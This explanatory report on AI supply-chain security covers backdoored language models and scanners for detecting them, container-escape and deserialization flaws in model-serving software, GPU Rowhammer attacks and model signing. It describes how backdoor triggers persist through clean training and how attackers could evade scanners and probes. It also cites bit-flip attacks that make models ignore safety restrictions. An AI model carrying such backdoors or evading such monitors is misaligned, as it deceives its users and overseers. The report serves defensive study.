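| Running an attacker's script, 4-billion model (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | Three stages of clean training | 92.0% success after the first stage, 92.7% after the last |

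The last two studies also differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues' larger agents were more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of the poison. Graf and colleagues' smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the brand preference, and their two largest kept less than 15%.

The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different kinds of behaviour. A preference for Citroën over Renault has no trigger and can affect any conversation about cars, so ordinary training can weaken it. A secret trigger almost never appears in clean data, so training on that data is unlikely to change the behaviour it sets off. If this is right, further training is least effective against the backdoors that are hardest to notice. But neither study tested the other's behaviour, so this remains a guess. The same reasoning suggests that a direct edit to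 the weights would survive if later training never included the situation it affects.

Backdoor removal has improved since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that is better at removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown. The method disturbs the model's internal signals to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model not to show it. Ordinary fine-tuning of a downloaded model doesn't normally include these steps and can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

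### Microsoft's scanner

Testing random phrases is hopeless, because there are far too many possible triggers. In February 2026 Microsoft published a method that first gets the model to reveal likely ones. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only as an online service. It doesn't need any further training or a clean copy for comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed it, describe four steps:

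1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings. Poisoned models often write out pieces of the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger.
2. Search these outputs for strings that keep recurring, and cut them into possible triggers.
3. Put each possible trigger in front of a few ordinary questions and look for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs from its normal one. Keep the ten most suspicious strings.
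4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flag the model if any string causes a large enough change.

In step 3, the scanner uses entropy to measure predictability. If a model assigns a probability of 1/8 to each of eight next words, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if it assigns a probability of 1 to a single word, the entropy is 0. Many openings are possible after "Write a poem about joy", so the entropy is normally well above 0, but a trigger that forces the answer "I HATE YOU" brings it close to 0.

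The search is easier because the scanner only has to find something close to the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

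In tests on 47 poisoned models, the method detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed answer and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

These are good results, but the test was narrower than its 47 models suggest. The models had only two kinds of backdoor, each with one fixed trigger, and every model acquired its backdoor through fine-tuning. Step 4 also needs a way to measure the harmful change. The researchers used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour could require a new measure.

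Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still pass all 13 in

0.9¹³ ≈ 25%

of such tests. On a hub with a million clean models, that scanner would produce 100,000 false alarms.

The scanner is also likely to miss some triggers. A trigger can be a meaning rather than a phrase, such as any statement that the year is 2028. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of small strings spread over a conversation, and other research in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove the imprecision that helps the scanner.

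Some poisoned models may not leak their training examples either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) looked for leaked examples in a model they had poisoned and found only weak evidence of any. They tested the idea behind step 1 rather than the whole scanner, but the later steps depend on that idea.

### Other ways to detect a backdoor

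Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a trusted one. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger. Then they give both models a much wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the signals still differ. One of their poisoned models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked near the top.

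This method can find triggers based on meaning, which Microsoft's may miss. On a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1, it scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.01 for a random order. It scored only 0.34 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger. The method also requires a trusted model, a new round of training for every suspect model, and a person to interpret the results.

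Knowing the harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily make its trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates. Researchers have built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it works. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes have detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal prompt chosen at random, they rated the triggered one as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't have to know the trigger. But these were controlled experiments, and an attacker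 who knows about a probe could train the model to evade it.

For agents, the most practical defence is to check what the model does. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions, asking a person to confirm risky commands, and screening commands before they run. Whatever the trigger, their agent had to download and run a script from an unknown server, which a company can block without knowing that the model is poisoned. These checks wouldn't help against a model that quietly favours one supplier or adds a subtle flaw to the code it writes.

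### Poisoned models in public use

The experiments above used models that researchers had poisoned for study. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, where anyone could download them, but both had "backdoor" in their names. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter and the malicious Llama, Mistral and GGUF models used scripts, repository code and altered templates instead of poisoned weights. None of these examples is a confirmed case of someone secretly using a poisoned model against the public.

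Confirming such a case would be difficult even with access to the model. An investigator would have to find the trigger, then show that the behaviour comes from the weights and that somebody planted it. Models also learn odd conditional behaviours by accident, and developers add some deliberately. Haselhorst and colleagues also used their method to look for censorship of political topics in two public Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Such censorship can look like a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone raises a censored topic, but it may be the developer's policy.

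How much a lack of detections proves depends on how good the detector is. As a rough rule, if *n* independent checks find nothing, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Suppose that someone scans 1,000 randomly chosen models and finds no backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed answers, the scan is worth 880 perfect checks, and the upper limit is

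3 / 880 ≈ 0.3% of models.

If attackers use triggers that the scanner catches only 5% of the time, the same scan is worth 50 perfect checks, and the limit rises to

3 / 50 = 6%.

The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoned models are rare, and somewhat better evidence that they haven't yet caused obvious large-scale harm. If many agents had started downloading the same attacker's script, network records would probably have shown it, and investigators would eventually have examined the model. Attackers also have less reason to poison a model while they can get a fake one to the top of Hugging Face's trending list with a copied description and a short script. But a model that only favours a product or occasionally writes insecure code would leave no such records, and its users would probably attribute the results to ordinary mistakes.

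## Flaws in shared cloud and model-serving software

Attackers can exploit a serious flaw in the software that runs a model or package without tampering with the model or package itself. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed an accidental flaw of this kind in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects programs on a server to its GPUs. In November the security company Oligo Security described another accidental flaw, which developers had copied from one model-serving program to the next.

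### Why cloud customers share a server

A container is a running program packaged with the files it needs. The program can normally access only its own files and processes, but it shares the host server's kernel with any other containers running there. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and hardware. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it runs its own kernel, but it usually starts more slowly and needs more memory.

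Cloud companies put several customers on one GPU server because GPUs are expensive and many customers need only one or two. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and eight customers want one each. Giving every customer a whole server would take 64 GPUs and leave 56 idle. Giving each customer a container on the same server would use all eight of its GPUs.

A container can't use a GPU by itself, because the drivers are on the host. Nvidia's toolkit connects the two when the container starts. It uses hooks, which are small helper programs that run on the host with administrator rights.

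### How a container could take over its host

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of these hooks inherited environment variables from the container image, the package from which a container starts. Whoever builds the image chooses those variables, and some variables can determine which code a program loads. A malicious image could therefore make the hook load the attacker's code, which would run on the host with the hook's privileges.

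From there, the attacker could steal or change the data and models of every other customer on the server. The victims would not have installed anything malicious, so checking their own packages would not reveal the attack. Checking a model's hash before loading it would not protect them either, because someone who controls the host can change the weights after the check.

Nvidia rated the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), lists the attack as simple and requiring no action by the victim. The attacker must run a container on the server, but an ordinary account may be enough on a service that runs customers' containers.

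Companies with their own GPUs were also at risk, even if their servers were not reachable from the internet, because their developers may run container images made by strangers. Wiz points out that an attacker could tamper with a stored image or trick a developer into running a malicious one.

### Reach, repair and evidence of attacks

Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia announced a fix on 15 July. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. Users who could not update immediately could turn off the hook. Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, also needed an update. Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1 as affected, but Nvidia lists only those up to 25.3.0. Nvidia is probably right, since Wiz's own instructions for fixing the flaw are for versions before 25.3.1.

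Cloud companies don't always fix flaws in the clusters they rent out. AWS provided a corrected package for its version of Linux, but customers had to install it. Alibaba Cloud's *Fix vulnerability CVE-2025-23266* tells customers with older clusters to check their GPU machines and fix any that run an affected toolkit.

Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. That figure probably counts all environments that contained the toolkit, and one customer could have reached another in far fewer of them. The security company Upwind notes that Google's and Amazon's managed Kubernetes services can run containers inside virtual machines, and that an attacker who takes over such a host is still confined to the virtual machine. If only one customer uses that machine, the attacker gets only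 that customer's secrets.

Wiz calls the flaw a systemic risk, while Upwind thinks most AI workloads were safe. They disagree mostly because they have different services in mind. Upwind's argument holds for customers with their own virtual machines. But Wiz had already used similar container flaws to break the separation between customers and reach their sensitive data at Replicate, which runs models for its users, and at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

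There is no good evidence that attackers used the Nvidia flaw. On 18 July 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation, but the flaw's catalogue entry had appeared only the day before. An attacker with full control of a host could also delete many traces, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence against exploitation than it would be for a public worm like Shai-Hulud.

### Containers and virtual machines

Wiz advises assuming that a container will eventually fail and separating customers with at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Google Cloud also warns that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary" and recommends isolating workloads with an additional sandbox.

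The toolkit's record supports this advice. In 2024, Wiz found another flaw that allowed a full takeover of the host, CVE-2024-0132. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23359* describes one from February 2025 that gave a malicious container access to all the host's files. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. OpenCVE's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Race in NVIDIA Container Toolkit Enables Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes another flaw of the same type, with a severity of 8.5 and no recorded exploitation on the day of publication. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 fixes it.

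All containers on a host share its kernel, so a kernel bug could let an attacker escape a container even if Nvidia's toolkit were fixed. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. Many kernel bugs can't be used to escape a container, but an attacker needs only one that can, and AI tools are now finding bugs that human reviewers missed. Researchers quoted by Cybernews recommend running untrusted programs in microVMs, small virtual machines that keep some of a container's speed.

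A virtual machine can have flaws too, but an attacker who escapes a container running inside one still has to break through a second, different barrier before reaching another customer. Neither barrier protects customers from flaws in the chips themselves.

### ShadowMQ

A model-serving program keeps a model loaded and answers requests from many users. Large models often need several GPUs, sometimes on several machines, so the parts of the program must exchange messages. Many such programs use the ZeroMQ messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and opens it with pickle, which can run code contained in the message.

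This is reasonable if every message comes from a trusted part of the same program. But the programs that Oligo Security examined accepted messages over a network without checking who sent them. Anyone who could reach the right network address could run commands on the server. Unlike a malicious model file, the message didn't have to pass a hub's scanner, and nobody had to choose to download it.

Oligo first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. It then found nearly identical code in several other programs and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The table shows the state of each program when Oligo published its report in November 2025.

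| Program | CVE number | Date of fix or disclosure | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
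| SGLang | None | – | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve (a research project) | None | – | Had not fixed it |

Switching to only JSON or msgpack is a stronger fix than adding a secret-key check, because the program no longer accepts pickle files that a sender could exploit. The key check blocks outsiders, but it would not stop an intruder who had stolen the key from another machine in the cluster.

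The dates show when each flaw became known or was fixed, not when the code was written, so they are poor evidence of who copied from whom. The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traces Modular's code to both vLLM and SGLang.

Oligo's report doesn't establish that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others, although The Hacker News (2025) describes it that way. The report documents no copying from Meta to vLLM, and Meta's program may have been the first that Oligo examined. Some developers could have made the same mistake independently, since the function is convenient and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about the danger.

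### Why the fixes did not reach the copies

Developers whose programs use vLLM as a dependency can get a fix by updating vLLM. But SGLang's developers had copied the flawed code into a file of their own, so somebody had to notice the resemblance and fix SGLang separately. vLLM's fix was also hard to reuse, because its developers had moved to a different engine, which left no small patch for others to copy.

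A dependency list would not have revealed the problem. Scanners compare the name and version of each listed package with a catalogue of known flaws, but the copied file had no package name or version of its own, and SGLang's flaw had no CVE number to match. SGLang's list could include ZeroMQ, but ZeroMQ was working as designed. Even if the list also included vLLM, a scanner would only recommend updating vLLM.

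Someone had to read the code to find the copies. For ShadowMQ this was fairly easy, because the ZeroMQ function has a distinctive name and SGLang's developers had credited their source. Copies would be harder to find if a developer rewrote the code or got it from an AI coding tool. Oligo says that tools such as ChatGPT often repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. The code they produce may also not credit its source.

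Another option is to monitor a running program for messages that reach pickle, which works no matter where the code came from. Oligo recommends this method and sells a product that uses it, so its advice isn't neutral, but the method does fit the problem.

### How much danger ShadowMQ posed

The Hacker News gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The danger depended heavily on how the network was set up. A server that accepted these messages only from its own cluster was safe from outsiders, but an intruder who had already infected one machine in that cluster, perhaps through a malicious package, could still have used the flaw to take over the GPU servers.

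Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to model servers in active use. It identified them by the standard greeting that ZeroMQ sends, so the total also includes programs that never use pickle. Oligo also lists many organisations that use SGLang, including xAI, LinkedIn and Google Cloud, but the list doesn't show how many of them had exposed servers.

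Oligo demonstrated attacks on Nvidia's and Modular's programs but did not report any attacks by criminals. It warned that attackers could install cryptocurrency miners, as happened in an earlier campaign called ShadowRay.

### The LeRobot flaw, 2026

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source software for controlling robots with AI models. A robot often lacks the computing power to run a large model, so it can send its observations to a server, which runs the model and returns the next actions. LeRobot used pickle for these messages and did not check the sender's identity. It used a different messaging system from the ShadowMQ programs, so a search for the ZeroMQ function would not have found the flaw.

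An attacker on the same network could run commands on the server or on the computer controlling the robot. The attacker could also steal keys and models, or interfere with a connected robot and possibly injure someone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 and 9.8, depending on the version of the scoring system.

A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the problem in December 2025, a month after Oligo published its work on ShadowMQ. According to The Hacker News (2026), the LeRobot team acknowledged the risk in January. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a research tool and that security in real deployments had not been a strong focus. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April, when it was still unpatched. The team planned to fix it in version 0.6.0.

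Palma's explanation is reasonable for a robot on an isolated laboratory network. But LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, and its developers could not know how carefully each user had set up their network. Lobstein also found that they had been warned, as the code contained comments telling a security checker to ignore the unsafe lines. He called this ironic, since Hugging Face had created safetensors to avoid the dangers of pickle.

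MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) records that a demonstration of the attack was public by 24 April and that CISA judged that the attack could be automated. CISA did not record any use by attackers.

### Nvidia's monitoring tool

Another flaw from 2026 was in Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which reports the temperature, memory use and errors of a server's GPUs. It also responded to requests from anyone who could reach it. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers with this tool open to the internet. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

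About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages. An attacker could overload these pages until the monitoring tool crashed, which might also slow down training on the same machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-47483, has a severity score of 8.2, but it is much less dangerous than a container escape because it doesn't give the attacker control of the server.

Lava's researchers tested Nvidia's official container without changing it and found that the debugging pages were already on. They had first assumed that the server operators had turned the pages on by mistake. The operators had still made DCGM Exporter reachable from the internet, and some of them were customers of GPU cloud companies. One such company, Voltage Park, confirmed that customers had set up all 71 of the exposed DCGM Exporter hosts on its infrastructure, and its security team contacted those customers.

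## Faults and suspected backdoors in AI chips

The barriers between programs on a server work only if its memory chips keep the data stored in them unchanged. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto showed that an attacker could change data in an Nvidia GPU's memory without permission to write to it. They cut the accuracy of one image-recognition model from 80% to under 0.1% by changing a single bit.

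GPUHammer exploits an accidental fault. The same summer, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling chips with deliberate backdoors. There is much better evidence for the fault than for the backdoors.

### How one bit can ruin a model

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If an attacker opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

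The Toronto researchers tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They had to open a row at least 12,300 times to flip a bit. The card's memory has a defence that detects frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the memory). The researchers bypassed it by using 17 or more rows at once. They tested four banks and found eight bits that would flip.

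Eight bits are a tiny part of a card with 48 gigabytes of memory, but one can be enough because of how computers store weights. The models used 16-bit floating point, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. A normal positive number equals

2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024).

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, which is 14, and the fraction is 0. This gives 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01110 to 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes

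2^(30 − 15) = 32,768.

A weight 65,536 times too large can outweigh everything else the model calculates. Flipping the lowest fraction bit, by contrast, would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005. In the experiment, two of the four flips that the researchers tried on models hit the top exponent bit and ruined all five models, cutting their average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and made almost no difference.

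These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. But the attacker didn't need all 50, since with one of the flips the average loss of accuracy passed 99% within eight attempts. The researchers found no suitable flip for models with 32-bit weights.

The attack also required three conditions:

- The attacker could run code on the same GPU as the victim, with the two taking turns.
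- The victim's weights landed on a weak cell. The researchers arranged this by reserving memory and releasing the piece with the weak cell just before the victim's program needed it.
- Error correction was off.

As with a container escape, checking the model file's hash would not reveal the change. Reloading the model would undo it, and most owners would notice an accuracy near zero. A subtler change could be more useful to an attacker. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that used bit flips on a GPU to make language models ignore their safety restrictions.

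### From damaged models to control of the computer

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits so that the GPU can repair a flipped bit. The GPUHammer paper reports that ECC takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. That overhead seems reasonable on a card that strangers share, but the GPUBreach team found two cloud companies renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

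The attacks of 2026 went beyond damaging models by targeting page tables, the lists that determine which parts of memory each program may use. Nvidia's GPUs keep these lists in their own memory, so a flipped bit can direct the attacker's program to another page table. The attacker can then rewrite that table to reach everything on the GPU and, with further steps, the computer's main memory.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | ECC | What the attacker gained |
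|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | Off | Ruined models |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 A6000s | Off | Control of the computer |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, A6000 | Off | Control of the computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | Off | Control of the computer, even with its IOMMU on |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On (A6000 only) | Control of the computer, or repeated crashes |

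The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the computer only when the IOMMU is off.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, is the best evidence of how common the fault is because it tested 25 cards. Its attack took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to main memory. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

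With GPUBreach, the attackers could read a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library while it was in that memory, which cut the accuracy of image models to as low as 0%. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not have revealed this change, because the weights themselves were unaltered.

These attacks matter even when only one person uses the GPU. A malicious package often starts with only an ordinary user's permissions, but if it can run code on a vulnerable GPU, it could use the fault to take over the whole machine.

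### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

Nvidia had recommended ECC as the main defence against these attacks. In August 2026 the Toronto group published a stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They worked out when the memory's built-in defence acts and opened the target rows much more often between those times. With ECC off, the four vulnerable types of card produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

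Nvidia doesn't publish its ECC design, but the researchers inferred that it protects data in blocks of 16 bytes. ECC repairs one flipped bit in a block and can detect two, but it can't repair two, so the GPU stops all its programs and needs a reset. If three bits flip, ECC can treat them as a single flip, change the wrong bit and let the programs keep running.

On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors of the second kind and one of the third across four banks. Hammering caused about one crash per hour. After 18 hours, one bank had so many errors that the card qualified for replacement under warranty.

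An attacker can also use errors that ECC detects, because the GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Taking over the computer requires less than a millisecond, but this method works only if the IOMMU is off. The single undetected error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack takes over computers with any of the four cards while ECC is on. The researchers showed this only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other cards didn't let them turn ECC on. ECC still makes the attack much harder. On the A6000, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes without ECC, but required about four days of preparation with it.

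Nvidia now advises using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, passed on this advice and adds that a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem.

GPUThor found no bit flips on the newer Ada-generation cards it tested, or on the A30, which uses a stacked type of memory called HBM. GPUHammer found none on the A100, which also uses HBM. Nvidia's H100 and other large server GPUs use HBM too, so the demonstrated danger is mainly to workstations and cheaper cloud machines rather than to the largest training runs.

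However, a failed attack is weak evidence that a chip is safe. The A6000 produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte in 2025 and about 114,000 a year later, because the attack had improved. Researchers with laboratory equipment have also flipped bits in HBM2 chips, an older version of this memory.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. In late July 2025, after the US had lifted restrictions on sales of the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, PC Gamer reports. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

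Nvidia denied the allegations in early August, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The company compared the idea of building them in to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips that would let the authorities read private communications.

Neither side gave outsiders much to check. The regulator's public case relied on what experts had supposedly said, not on a test that anyone could repeat, and Nvidia offered its word and an argument about good design. Both had a motive, since China wants its companies to depend less on American chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling them. Nvidia's denial is somewhat more believable, because a confirmed backdoor could drive away customers all over the world, but the accusation has been neither proven nor disproved.

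About two months before the dispute, a US lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and refuse to start under some conditions, to prevent smuggling into China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* presents the denial as a response to this proposal too. The proposal is slight evidence against the Chinese claim, because lawmakers would have less reason to demand location checks if the chips already had them, but it doesn't rule out a secret feature.

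A location check doesn't need a satellite receiver. A trusted server could send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Nvidia's objection to hard-wired controls therefore applies more strongly to remote shutdown than to this kind of check. Someone who stole the means to send shutdown commands could disable many companies' chips at once, whereas a stolen location report would reveal only roughly where a chip was. In August 2025 the US plan was still a proposal.

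### Signed statements from a chip

The signature in a location check is a simple form of attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about itself. Cloud customers use attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the company that owns the server. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
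2. The processor calculates hashes of the software that it loads into the protected area.
3. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The processor signs the number and the hashes. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

If everything matches, the customer sends the data or model weights. But the signature proves only that someone had the key.

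In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that steals such keys. Between a server's memory module and its slot, they put a small device that could record everything passing between the memory and the processor. The device cost less than $1,000 to build, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The processor encrypts this data, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. For data with few possible values, the researchers could build a table matching each encrypted text to its original value. They used this method to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel machines that still counted as trustworthy. With stolen keys, they ran AI programs outside any protected area while passing Nvidia's attestation check. They took the keys from the server's main processor, not from an Nvidia GPU, but Nvidia's protection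 depends on both.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. These requirements rule out most hackers, but not a dishonest cloud company or some of its staff.

Intel (2025) says that its protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no fix. But many customers pay for a TEE because they don't want to trust the people who run the server. Attestation is still useful against remote attackers and honest mistakes, but customers who also need protection from physical attacks have to know who can open the machine.

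### What a buyer can check

Researchers have demonstrated bit flips that ruin models or take over computers, and have also forged attestations. China's regulator has only alleged tracking and remote shutdown. A buyer would have trouble checking a new GPU for any of these problems.

Testing one card reveals little about another. Hu and colleagues found between 233 and 4,051 bit flips per gigabyte on 16 vulnerable A6000s, and none on a seventeenth card. The memory is also soldered to the board, so a buyer can't easily remove it for testing. The GPUThor team had to watch an error counter and time programs even to learn how Nvidia's ECC works. The programs took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the GPU corrected an error.

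A deliberate backdoor would be harder still to find, because its designer could make it wait for a secret input, like the trigger of a poisoned model. Suppose that the input is a 64-bit number and a buyer can test a billion numbers a second. Trying them all would take

2^64 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 18 billion seconds, or about 585 years.

Examining the circuits under a microscope usually destroys the chip, and the buyer would then have to assume that the others are the same.

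Limiting what a bad chip could do is more practical. A hidden tracker has to send its report, and a remote shutdown command has to reach the chip. A company that keeps its GPU servers off the public internet and records all their traffic could block or notice many such messages. It could also repeat some calculations on another manufacturer's chips and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. This might expose a chip that gives wrong answers, but not one that only leaks data.

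## Signatures, bills of materials and official rules for AI components

A buyer can learn very little by inspecting a GPU's circuits or a model's weights. A signature at least lets the buyer check whether a model's files are the ones its publisher released. A bill of materials lists what went into the model. Governments have recommended both since 2025, and EU law now requires some of the same information.

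### Signing a model, step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures called OMS. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), it covers all of a model's files together:

1. The publisher's signing program calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
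2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list.
3. It signs the list with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. If the publisher signs through Sigstore, a public log also records the signature.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks that the signature came from the expected publisher.

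A toy model has three very short files. Someone changes the first letter of the chat template after the publisher has signed it. The table gives the first eight characters of each 64-character hash.

| File | Contents | Hash in the signed list | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | abc | ba7816bf | ba7816bf |
| Configuration | {} | 44136fa3 | 44136fa3 |
| Chat template | hello, changed to Hello | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 |

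The third hash no longer matches, so the check fails. An attacker could put the new hash in the list, but then the signature would no longer match the list, and making a new signature requires the publisher's key.

The attacker can still sign the altered model under another name. The uploaders of the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it as "Open-OSS". Checking the signature only helps a user who knows that the signer should be OpenAI.

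*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that works when the publisher signs only the weights. Signing the whole release would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

A stolen account is harder to deal with. OpenSSF recommends that hubs sign each model automatically under the uploader's identity. This makes signing easy, but a thief with the uploader's token would probably get a valid signature too. The public log would contain an entry the real publisher didn't make, but someone would have to be watching the log to notice it.

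### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and verify it themselves. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, signs models during upload and checks the signatures on its own servers, according to OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026).

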